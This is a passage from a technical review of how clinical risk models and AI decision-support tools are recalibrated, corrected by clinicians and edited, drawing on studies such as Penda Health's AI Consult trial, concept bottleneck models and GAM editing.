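Recalibration changes the predicted risks themselves. In the logistic form introduced earlier, logit(*q*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*), the intercept *a* multiplies every patient's odds by e^*a*. With *a* = −0.7 and *b* = 1, for example, a risk of 20% becomes about 11%.

The slope *b* corrects predicted risks that are too extreme or too moderate. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome, and near 0% for a group in which 25% do. If the predictions were 95% and 5%, a slope of 0.37 with *a* = 0 would change them to about 75% and 25% and leave a prediction of 50% unchanged.

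If the hospital keeps its threshold, recalibration also changes which patients trigger an alert. With *a* = −0.7 and *b* = 1, a threshold of 0.15 on the new scores picks out the same patients as a threshold of 0.26 on the old ones. If a hospital had already raised its threshold to 0.26 because of complaints, and then recalibrated without lowering it, it would correct the same problem twice and send alerts only for old scores above 0.41.

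Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs far less data than refitting a whole model. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never performed better than recalibration, and it often needed substantially more data to do as well. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, software checked the calibration of models for hospital patients with COVID-19 after every 500 patients, using data from the most recent 2,000. It updated a model when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as changing both numbers.

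Recalibration can also focus on predicted risks near the alert threshold, where errors are more likely to change decisions. If the threshold is 15%, predicting a patient's risk as 10% instead of 20% prevents an alert, but predicting 80% instead of 90% does not. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) proposed giving more weight to patients near the threshold when fitting the correction. They evaluated the result by net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, weighted by the harm of a false alert relative to the benefit of a correct one.

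A correction that fits one group of patients may fail on another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease. After isotonic recalibration, the models had no measurable calibration error on the original data, but on records from a different hospital population, every model's average calibration error exceeded 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test was deliberately harsh, with seven of the 24 inputs missing from the new records. The models also ranked the new patients little better than chance, which no recalibration could have fixed.

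### Why dismissals make poor outcomes

The analyst should fit *a* and *b* to patients' outcomes, such as whether they developed sepsis under a fixed definition, rather than to clinicians' dismissals of alerts, even though the log already contains dismissals and they arrive within hours.

But doctors also dismiss correct alerts. In the earlier example they dismissed ten, so an analyst who counted every dismissal as "no sepsis" would find sepsis in only 22% of the patients with alerts. If the average predicted risk of these patients was 30%, close to the true share, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model overstates risk and would choose an intercept of about −0.4, which cuts everyone's odds by a third. With the threshold still at 0.15, patients with old scores between 0.15 and 0.21 would no longer trigger alerts. If the hospital recalibrated again on the remaining alerts and doctors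 kept dismissing alerts for known cases, the scores would fall further, even though the patients had not changed.

An analyst who also treats the absence of an alert as "no sepsis" loses the ten missed cases, leaving 30 of the ward's 50 cases in the data.

In a trial in Kenyan primary care, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) asked a panel of family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, from a language model that checks clinicians' notes. The panel rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians did not follow 232 of the 1,000, and at least 150 of those contained good advice, because the panel rated the advice as neutral or poor in only 82 alerts. The panel judged the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Adjusting the system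 to reduce rejections would have removed many alerts that the panel thought were right.

Outcomes taken from patients' records can also mislead, because a correct alert can look false if treatment works. A doctor who sees the alert may give antibiotics early enough to prevent organ dysfunction, and the record will then show no sepsis. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) warns that calibration can drift faster when clinicians change their behaviour in response to a model's output. Clinicians can help by reviewing a random sample of all patients' records and judging who had or was developing sepsis. This takes longer than counting dismissals, but it includes patients who had no alert.

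### Continuous recalibration with guarantees

A hospital can recalibrate once a year or let software adjust *a* and *b* each time it learns a patient's outcome. Frequent updates respond faster to change, but a run of unusual patients can push the scores in the wrong direction. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that limits how much harm such updates can do on average.

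Their method starts with a probability distribution over the values of *a* and *b*, centred on estimates from an initial set of patients. After each outcome, it uses Bayes' theorem to shift the distribution towards values that would have predicted that outcome better. The narrower the starting distribution, the more slowly the scores change. In a second version, *a* and *b* may jump at any time with a small probability, so the software can adapt when the patients or the hospital's practices change.

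Feng and colleagues measure error by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.22, the error is 1.51 if she has sepsis and 0.25 if she does not. They then define two kinds of regret:

- *Type I regret* is the average extra error from updating the model instead of leaving the original alone. It is zero if updating helped.
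- *Type II regret* is the average extra error compared with the best series of updates that anyone could have chosen in hindsight.

A hospital that never updates its model has no Type I regret but may have large Type II regret. Feng and colleagues proved upper limits on both kinds of regret that hold no matter how the patients change or how poor the original model is. Users choose the starting distribution to meet a limit. In the recalibration tests, the limit on Type I regret was 5% of the original model's initial error.

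In simulations with 500 patients at a time, the method reduced an index of calibration error (zero is ideal) from 0.828 to 0.265, and the version that allows jumps reduced it to 0.241. Feng and colleagues also predicted chronic obstructive pulmonary disease using records of 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system. The AUROC rose from 0.904 to about 0.925 when they combined the original model with a second one that the software kept refitting, so the gain came partly from retraining.

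The guarantee applies to the average over the whole period, so updating could make predictions worse for a month, or for a small group of patients, without breaking the limit. The guarantee also concerns error measured against the outcomes the software receives, so if those outcomes are dismissals, the method will become good at predicting dismissals.

Later work has not identified a single best method. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that Bayesian updating did best in simulations with little data and new predictors. In its real example, where the outcome was rare and conditions changed quickly, no method consistently beat the others. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) applies a related guarantee to a group of five models. When conditions changed suddenly halfway through a 1,000-step test,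 the software shifted weight from a model that had become less accurate to two that had not. The paper presents it as an advantage that clinical staff would not have to recalibrate by hand, but this also leaves clinicians with no part in the adjustment unless they supply the outcomes.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The most detailed account of adjusting alerts in live care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. As they type their notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the text to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check for errors. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open, and a red pop-up shows advice that the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

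*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians used an earlier version that gave advice only on request. The advice on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, 67 of which ended up in the final notes. Getting clinicians to follow more of the advice was therefore not a safe goal in itself.

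*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda redesigned the tool without retraining the model. Because GPT-4o returns a colour instead of a numerical risk, the team moved the threshold by rewriting the prompt and its examples. Gaps in the patient's history had triggered too many red alerts, so the team made that criterion more lenient, but missing vital signs still triggered one. The team also changed when the tool checks the notes. In an early design, it checked them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

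Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic, on 30 January 2025. In surveys and group discussions during the first month, clinicians reported further problems, and the team stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics did not have. Staff who watched clinicians at work also found that responses were arriving too late to be useful, which testing had not revealed. Engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds. The share of rated responses that got a thumbs-down fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7%, although clinicians rated only one response in eight.

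Penda measured ignored alerts by counting visits in which the tool's last response in any category was still red. At first this happened in 35% to 40% of visits, whether the clinician could see the alerts or the software ran silently. The share later fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. More lenient prompts alone cannot explain the difference, because they would have reduced red responses in both groups. Clinicians who could see the alerts must have changed what they did or wrote down.

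The adjustments may have contributed to this change, but so did coaching and feedback. From 1 March, respected colleagues coached clinicians every week, and Penda told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The timing suggests that the coaching and feedback mattered more than the new prompts, because in the first month, while the team was revising the prompts, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer visits in red than those without it.

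Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. For each period, the table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with AI Consult.

| Type of error | First month | After 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

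Each figure compares clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, so it measures the effect of the whole tool. The change between the columns is the closest the study comes to measuring the effect of the adjustments, but it also includes the effects of coaching, faster responses and the clinicians' growing experience. The change is also uncertain. For treatment errors, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (−3.0% to 11.1% in the first month and 6.8% to 18.3% afterwards). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

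The ratings also revealed errors that the colours did not flag. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red response for treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended green. The error rate for the choice of tests was about 30% whatever the colour. Clinicians who saw a green tick had no reason to complain, so their feedback was unlikely to reveal errors in visits that ended green.

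Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure.

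The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The expert panel did rate the AI group's notes better, with 74% higher odds of a more favourable rating for the recorded diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan.

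The trial added no incentives for clinicians to follow the advice, so it tests the adjusted tool's performance in ordinary use better than the earlier study did. But the comparison group had no AI Consult. To measure the effect of the adjustments, Penda would have had to give some clinicians the original prompts and others the revised ones, with the same coaching and response times.

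## Correcting inputs, intermediate findings and single model terms

Changing a threshold affects every later patient, but many errors concern one patient and have a cause a clinician can identify, such as a mistyped blood pressure or a finding on a scan that the software missed. The clinician can correct the blood pressure or finding and have the unchanged model recalculate the risk. If the error comes from one part of the model, experts can sometimes change that part by hand, which also affects later patients.

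### Wrong inputs

Suppose the 67-year-old woman with pneumonia was breathing 24 times a minute, but the nurse typed 42. Her doctor counts her breaths and corrects the entry. Her predicted risk falls from 0.22 to 0.13, below the threshold of 0.15, so the alert closes. This is a one-case adjustment, although the corrected entry may also affect her later scores.

The doctor could also have silenced the alert by changing a correct value. If he was sure that she did not have sepsis, he might have entered a heart rate of 88 instead of the measured 118. The software would process this entry like any other, but the record would contain a false measurement that the night doctor, the pharmacist and other models might rely on. The false entry would also hide his disagreement with the alert, whereas an override would have recorded it and left the data unchanged. One way to tell a real correction from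 a change made to silence the alert is to ask whether the doctor would make the same change if it raised the risk.

Doctors may still want to know how the score would respond to a different value, and software can let them try this on a temporary copy. The change in score shows only how the model responds, not how treatment would affect the patient. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Swelling may help a model predict arthritis without causing it, so changing the value changes the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis. Likewise, if the predicted risk falls when a doctor types in a lower heart rate, that does not mean slowing the woman's heart would treat her infection.

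Inputs are often missing rather than wrong. *Assessment of the Feasibility of automated, real-time clinical decision support* examined whether software could calculate two standard emergency scores, CURB-65 for pneumonia and HEART for chest pain, from health records. Staff entered history and examination findings late and did not document every component. A doctor who supplies a missing value may improve the score, but only if the model was trained on values recorded in the same way.

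Correcting an input could make a model's prediction worse. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia dataset that records a heart rate of 0 for the 91% of patients whose heart rate staff did not measure or assumed to be normal. No patient has a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. If a doctor replaced a 0 with a true heart rate of 80, the model would have to calculate a risk from a value that never appeared in its training data.

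### Concept bottleneck models

Correcting an input is harder when the input is an image, because no single pixel is wrong. A concept bottleneck model gives the clinician something to correct by first predicting concepts, which are findings a clinician can name, such as "irregular border". It works in two stages, and a clinician can act between them:

1. The first part of the model, usually a neural network, takes the image and predicts a value for each concept.
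2. The second part calculates the output from the concept values alone.
3. The clinician compares the concept values with the image and replaces any that are wrong. Researchers call this replacement an intervention.
4. The second part calculates the output again, with the same weights.

Consider an invented model that estimates the risk that a mole is a melanoma from two concepts, an irregular border and the presence of several colours:

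logit(risk) = −2 + 2.5 · border + 1.5 · colours.

For one mole, the first part predicts scores of 0.3 for border and 0.8 for colours. The logit is −2 + 0.75 + 1.2 = −0.05, which is a risk of 49%. The dermatologist sees that the border is irregular and sets that score to 1. This raises the logit to −2 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 and the risk to 85%.

With an override, the dermatologist would have replaced the 49% with her own estimate of the risk. The intervention required her to judge only the border, and the model's weights still determined how much the border counted. This division of work makes sense if clinicians are better at recognising findings than at combining them into a probability, but it doesn't help if the weights are wrong.

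*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a second kind of intervention, in which the user edits the raw input. For example, if the software misses faint dots on a skin image, the user can digitally enhance them until it detects them. In a hospital, this would raise the same problem as the false heart rate, because the image is part of the patient's record. Correcting the concept value instead leaves the image unchanged.

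### The knee X-ray experiment

Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" and tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-rays and the accompanying clinical data. Their models predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. Before any corrections, the main versions had a typical error (root mean square error) of 0.42 to 0.44 grades, compared with 0.44 for a standard neural network, so predicting the concepts first did not reduce accuracy.

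The researchers then simulated corrections without involving a radiologist. Software replaced the model's concept values with the values in the dataset, which radiologists had recorded earlier. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would require careful studies with people. The simulation also favoured the method, because radiologists use these same ten findings to assign the grade, so supplying the correct findings revealed much of the answer.

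The benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the model. In one version, they trained the second part on the true concept values. That version was slightly less accurate than the others before any corrections but the most accurate once software had corrected all ten concepts. In the other versions, they trained the second part on the first part's imperfect predictions, so the true values were less like its training inputs.

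One model got slightly worse when it received the true concept values. Koh and colleagues had trained both of its parts together and given far more weight to predicting the grade than to predicting the concepts, so its concept values no longer matched the findings they were named after. The value for "bone spur", for instance, might also have reflected other signs of arthritis in the image. Replacing it with the true value would then have removed information that the second part used to predict the grade.

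Researchers call this extra information "leakage." A radiologist could not have predicted the problem from how well the model graded X-rays before the correction. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty during training that limits how much extra information the concept values can carry. In its simulations, accuracy rose steadily with each additional group of corrected concepts.

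More recent medical work still relies on simulated corrections, although in one study dermatology clinicians made the corrections themselves. *TRACE* (2026) presents a model that uses brain scans to judge how a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. The researchers tested it on five subsets of the data using macro-F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each of four possible responses and averages the results. The model's two lowest initial scores were 0.359 and 0.388, and simulated corrections raised them by 14 and 26 percentage points respectively. On the subset where it did best, it started at 0.696 and stopped improving after two corrections. Corrections may therefore be most useful where the model performs worst, which is also where clinicians would have the most concept values to correct.

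### Choosing what to check

Checking every concept could take a doctor longer than reading the image unaided. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a basic concept bottleneck model needed an average of 13 interventions per image to raise its accuracy from about 68% to 90% on a standard test of bird identification. Few doctors would answer 13 questions about each scan, so the software needs to prompt them to check the concepts that matter most.

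A common rule is to ask first about the concept whose predicted value is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. For the mole, this would be the border (0.3) rather than the colours (0.8). But this rule can waste questions. If the model had a third concept with a predicted value of 0.5 and a weight of only 0.1, the software would ask about it first, though either answer would change the risk by little more than one percentage point.

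Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose concepts by their effect on the case at hand. They approximate the part of the model that predicts an answer from the concepts with a set of small decision trees, then ask a person to check the combinations of concepts whose contributions differ most between the possible answers. They had in mind settings such as emergency rooms, where a doctor has time to check only a few findings, but they tested the method on birds, news articles and restaurant reviews.

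In one example, a model predicted five stars for a four-star review because it put too much weight on the customer's expectations, which the review did not mention. The new method listed that concept among the first to check, and one intervention corrected the rating. The other methods did not find the concept. The same approach might help a radiologist, but these tests did not involve reading scans or treating patients.

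Software can also use each answer to update related concepts. In the basic model, correcting the border leaves the value for colours at 0.8, even if moles with irregular borders usually have several colours. Singhi and colleagues add a small neural network that, after each correction, re-estimates only the concepts whose values the user has not supplied. It might raise the value for colours to 0.9, which would increase the mole's risk from 85% to 86%. In some of their tests, which used pictures of birds, other animals and celebrities, this reduced the number of interventions needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70%.

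A hospital can add the extra network to a fixed model, but the network needs its own validation, like the small correcting models described earlier. Updating related concepts is also risky for unusual patients. If a mole has an irregular border but only one colour, a correct answer about the border could push the value for colours further from the truth. A dermatologist would notice this only if the screen showed which other values had changed.

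### When interventions help

Correcting one finding can make a prediction worse even if the correction is right. Suppose the mole is a melanoma with an irregular border and a single colour. The true values are 1 for border and 0 for colours, so the model's predictions of 0.3 and 0.8 are both wrong, but the errors largely cancel. If the dermatologist corrects only the colours and stops there, the estimated risk drops from 49% to 22%, which is worse than if she had changed nothing. Correcting the border too raises it to 62%.

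Developers can train models to reduce this kind of harm, but a model can also appear less harmful simply because it responds weakly to every correction. Error here is measured as it was for recalibration, by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For the mole, correcting only the colours adds 0.78 to the original error, while correcting both concepts reduces the original error by 0.24. If each correction moved the logit only half as far, the harm would fall to 0.35, but the benefit would also fall, to 0.13.

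In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in models that classify breast ultrasound images as benign or malignant. Specialists had labelled six kinds of finding in each image, such as the margin and orientation of the lesion, and the researchers used these labels to simulate corrections. They compared models trained to minimise the average error across possible corrections with those trained to minimise the worst error.

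When both kinds started from the same uncorrected prediction, training for the worst case reduced benefit by more than it reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven combinations of training data and three collections of images. A hospital that chose between the two kinds by harm alone would have picked the less helpful one for every collection, so it would also need to look at the error after correction.

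Skirzyński and colleagues built an artificial task to isolate other causes of failure, in which models sort pictures of robots into two types. They wrote the rule that determines each robot's type, so they knew which concepts mattered and could supply perfect corrections. They also simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. An ordinary neural network without concepts was 88% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of a basic concept bottleneck model.

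| Concepts used by the model | No corrections | Perfect corrections | Corrections by the 80% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Those that people would list from a limited sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| The same list, labelled by software | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |

In the second row, even perfect corrections left the model less accurate than the ordinary network. The concept list named the types of feet in the training pictures, but 40% of the test robots had other types, and users could not add a finding that was not on the list. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly and 92% of the rest. A skin model without a concept for a rare kind of lesion would have the same limitation, and the dermatologist would need to override its output instead.

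The third row shows severe leakage. The researchers checked this by rounding each predicted concept value to 0 or 1, so that 0.3 became 0 and 0.8 became 1. Rounding changed none of the model's yes-or-no answers about the concepts, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had relied on information in the exact values, which any intervention would remove. Using software to label concepts saves specialists' expensive time, but it can leave clinicians with a model that gets worse when they correct it. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop on two real datasets.

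When the expert is imperfect, checking more concepts can also lower accuracy. With the concepts in the true rule, accuracy was 88.6% when the simulated expert checked at most one concept per robot, but 86.0% when the expert checked every uncertain one. Some of the extra answers presumably replaced correct predictions with mistakes.

The benefit also depends on which mistakes the expert makes. Corrections from a language model about as accurate as the simulated expert achieved only 11% of the benefit of perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert's. The language model did no better than chance at recognising whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction. Similarly, a radiologist's corrections would do little for a scan if the radiologist and the model being corrected were both unreliable on the same finding.

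Real users intervene less mechanically than software does. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 705 members of the public, who either judged whether emails were fraudulent or told apart two species of sparrow. Participants worked without help, saw only the model's answer, saw its answer and concepts, or saw both and could change the concepts. The model was right about 80% of the items they saw.

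In the email study, participants without help were right 76% of the time. Accuracy was 81% for those who saw only the answer and 83% for those who saw the concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences among the three groups with help were not statistically significant. Seeing the concepts seemed to help when the model was wrong. Participants who saw them judged 68% of those emails correctly, while those who saw only the answer judged 55% correctly.

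Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that interventions improved accuracy only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actually used the controls. Scans may be difficult to read, but the concepts in them may also be hard to identify. In the ultrasound study, for example, two specialists labelled the images independently, and a senior colleague had to settle their disagreements.

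### Editing an additive model

An intervention corrects the values that go into a model's calculation for one patient. If the calculation itself is at fault, every similar patient will have the same error, and the repair has to change the model. Experts can do this by hand in a generalised additive model, the sum of curves described earlier. Each curve is one term of the sum:

logit(risk) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

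Here *b* is a fixed number, *x*₁ might be the patient's age, and *f*₁ is a curve that gives the amount each age adds to or subtracts from the logit. An editor can redraw the curve for age without changing the others. Some versions, including the one Caruana and colleagues used, also have terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, so an editor has to check whether a feature appears in more than one term.

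The best-known example of a term that needed editing comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals hoped to admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's methods learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

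The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, and they had probably learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. The researchers knew several ways to repair this, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns a network might contain, so they chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

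Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem and fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. It ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression (AUROC 0.857 versus 0.843). It also contained the same asthma term, but an expert could now see the term on a graph and remove or redraw it.

Suppose that term subtracts 0.4 from the logit, and that a patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 12% without it. With the term, the model predicts 8.4%, so a hospital that admits patients whose predicted risk is above 10% would send her home. Removing the term raises her predicted risk to 12%, and redrawing the term to add 0.4 raises her predicted risk to 17%. The hospital would admit her after either edit.

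The records cannot show how many patients with asthma would have died at home, because hospitals had treated them intensively. Clinicians therefore have to use their judgement to set the size of the new term. A standard accuracy test could even make the edited model look worse, because the patients in the test data received the same intensive treatment as those in the training data. A hospital still has to test an edited model before release, but with a test suited to the decision the hospital wants to make.

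### Correlated features

Removing one term may leave part of the problem in others. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. They suspected that this was because, as with asthma, these patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care. Many people with asthma could also have one of these conditions on their record.

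Suppose the patient with asthma also has chronic lung disease, which subtracts another 0.3 from the logit. Her predicted risk before the edit is 6.3%. Removing the asthma term raises it only to 9.2%, so the hospital would still send her home. An expert who looked only at the asthma graph would think the problem was solved. To check, the hospital would have to compare predictions for patients with asthma, including those with related conditions, before and after the edit.

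Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model could make the pattern harder to find. The new model could reproduce much of the old effect through chronic lung disease, wheezing or other features that often accompany asthma, and experts would have no asthma term to inspect. Editing the asthma term by hand avoids this problem because the other terms don't change.

An edit can also remove information that clinicians would later have corrected. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues trained a model under a rule that the weight for having knees could not be negative, which set it to zero. The software detected knees no better than chance, so the rule made the model more accurate before corrections. But correcting all the concepts raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight without the rule, because corrections to the knees no longer had an effect.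 When trained on true concept values, the restricted model was only slightly less accurate than the unrestricted one (91.5% compared with 93.0%), so it would probably have passed an ordinary accuracy check.

### GAM Changer

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents an editor that lets doctors change the curves of an additive model on screen. In the paper's example, doctors smooth the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia between ages 81 and 87, because they expect the risk to rise gradually. One panel shows how the edit changes the model's performance, and another describes the patients it affects. A third keeps a history of edits, where doctors can record their reasons, compare versions and undo changes.

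Doctors may disagree about whether a curve needs smoothing. Caruana and colleagues saw a jump in risk at about age 86 in their pneumonia model. They thought it might be a statistical accident, or that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently in a way that increased their risk of death. Smoothing the jump would improve the model if it was an accident, but would hide a real danger if it came from treatment. They suggested fitting the model to another sample to see whether the jump persisted, which would give doctors better grounds for an edit than the shape of the curve.

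An edit to a curve applies to every later patient whose value falls in the edited range. A doctor may ask for a change to the age curve with one 84-year-old in mind, but it would also change the predicted risk of a healthy 84-year-old runner and a frail woman of 82. If the record only shows whether a patient has a history of asthma, redrawing the asthma term would raise the predicted risk of a man whose last attack was in childhood as much as that of a woman who uses an inhaler every day.

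There is little evidence that doctors can use such an editor well. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports very positive feedback from two workshops for physicians. It also describes how two physicians edited models that predict the risk of sepsis and pneumonia, and says that a large hospital would use an adapted version of the edited sepsis model. Both physicians belonged to the research team, so their experience is weak evidence of how doctors without the team's support would manage.

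Model size is another limit. An expert can review the 56 terms of the pneumonia model in one sitting, but Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000. For that one, they suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a patient's risk. Doctors can then check the few that matter most for that patient, but they will find a faulty term only if they review someone it affects.

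## Storing corrections and applying them to later patients

Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to hospital an hour after his chest pain began. His electrocardiogram and first troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, are normal, and a language model that advises on his care recommends sending him home. His doctor disagrees. She can reject the advice without comment, or explain that he should stay for a repeat test because troponin takes hours to rise. Either response affects only his care. If the system stored her explanation, it could also use it for the next patient who arrives soon after the pain starts.

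### Rejecting advice and correcting it

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared these two responses using 300 recorded cases: 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 at a US hospital, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. Software released each patient's findings in the order doctors could have known them. At each stage, an AI system recommended tests and treatment and advised whether the patient should go home.

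The researchers looked in each case for the first decision that an automated judge considered unacceptable, potentially harmful or based on invented facts. They then reran the case from that point with four kinds of feedback: none, a message telling the system to reconsider because its decision had not been accepted, a structured correction, or the same correction in ordinary prose. The structured correction gave the problem, the right action and the reason, listed acceptable next steps and withdrew any false facts. The system then made its next two decisions as new findings arrived.

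Reviewers with clinical backgrounds assessed 150 of these errors and the decisions that followed, without knowing which feedback the system had received. Senior physicians settled the widest disagreements.

| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next decision | New potentially unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection alone | 24.8% | 19.7% |
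| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting an output without correcting it was hardly better than giving no feedback, presumably because the rejection did not indicate what to change. The prose correction resolved 72.6% of errors, so the benefit came from the correction's content rather than its layout.

New potentially unsafe problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after a structured correction than after a rejection (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). In 21.4% of cases, the system fixed the original error and then made a new potentially unsafe decision. The structured correction was still the better response, because the next decision was free of the original error, clinically defensible and not potentially unsafe in 56.0% of cases, compared with 15.0% after a rejection.

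The new problems may arise partly because a correction can go out of date while the patient is still in hospital. On Monday, the doctor rightly corrects the system to treat the man's chest pain as a possible heart attack. On Tuesday, his repeat troponin is normal and a scan shows another cause, but the system may still follow the correction and recommend treatment for a heart attack. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13% after a rejection. If each affected case had one new problem, such claims would explain about a third of the 10.5-point difference, leaving the rest unexplained.

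A language model wrote the corrections. The reviewers rated 72% of them clinically valid and found that 9% introduced a new risk. Doctors might write better corrections, although a doctor with several patients waiting would probably write shorter ones. The reviewers agreed in only 84 of the 150 cases that there had been an error. In those 84, the structured correction's advantage over rejection in resolving errors was 54 points, compared with 48.8 points in the full sample, so the effect did not depend on the doubtful cases.

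Doctors who check only the final diagnosis would miss many of the decisions that need correcting. In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision.

Each correction in this experiment applied only to the patient it was made for. Reusing corrections for other patients is harder, because two patients usually differ more than one patient does from one day to the next.

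### How a correction memory works

A correction memory is a store of past corrections that a fixed model consults on later cases. It works in four steps:

1. *Write*: the software saves the case and the clinician's correction, preferably with the reason and the date.
2. *Index*: a fixed neural network turns the case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists.
3. *Retrieve*: when a new patient arrives, the software makes the same kind of list and finds the stored cases closest to it.
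4. *Apply*: the software combines the retrieved corrections with the model's output or, for a language model, adds them to the prompt.

For a model that produces a risk *p*, a simple way to apply the corrections is

*p*′ = (1 − *w*) · *p* + *w* · *m*.

Here *m* is the average label of the similar corrected cases, with "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0, and *w* is the weight given to the memory. Suppose the model gives a patient a risk of 0.30, *w* is 0.4, and clinicians corrected all three of the most similar cases to "positive". The new risk is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58. If one of the three is labeled "negative" instead, *m* falls to 2/3 and the new risk is 0.45. With an alert threshold of 0.50, changing that one label means the patient no longer gets an alert.

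A smaller *w* limits both the damage from bad entries and the benefit of good ones. With *w* = 0.4, even unanimous "positive" corrections would raise a risk of 0.10 to only 0.46.

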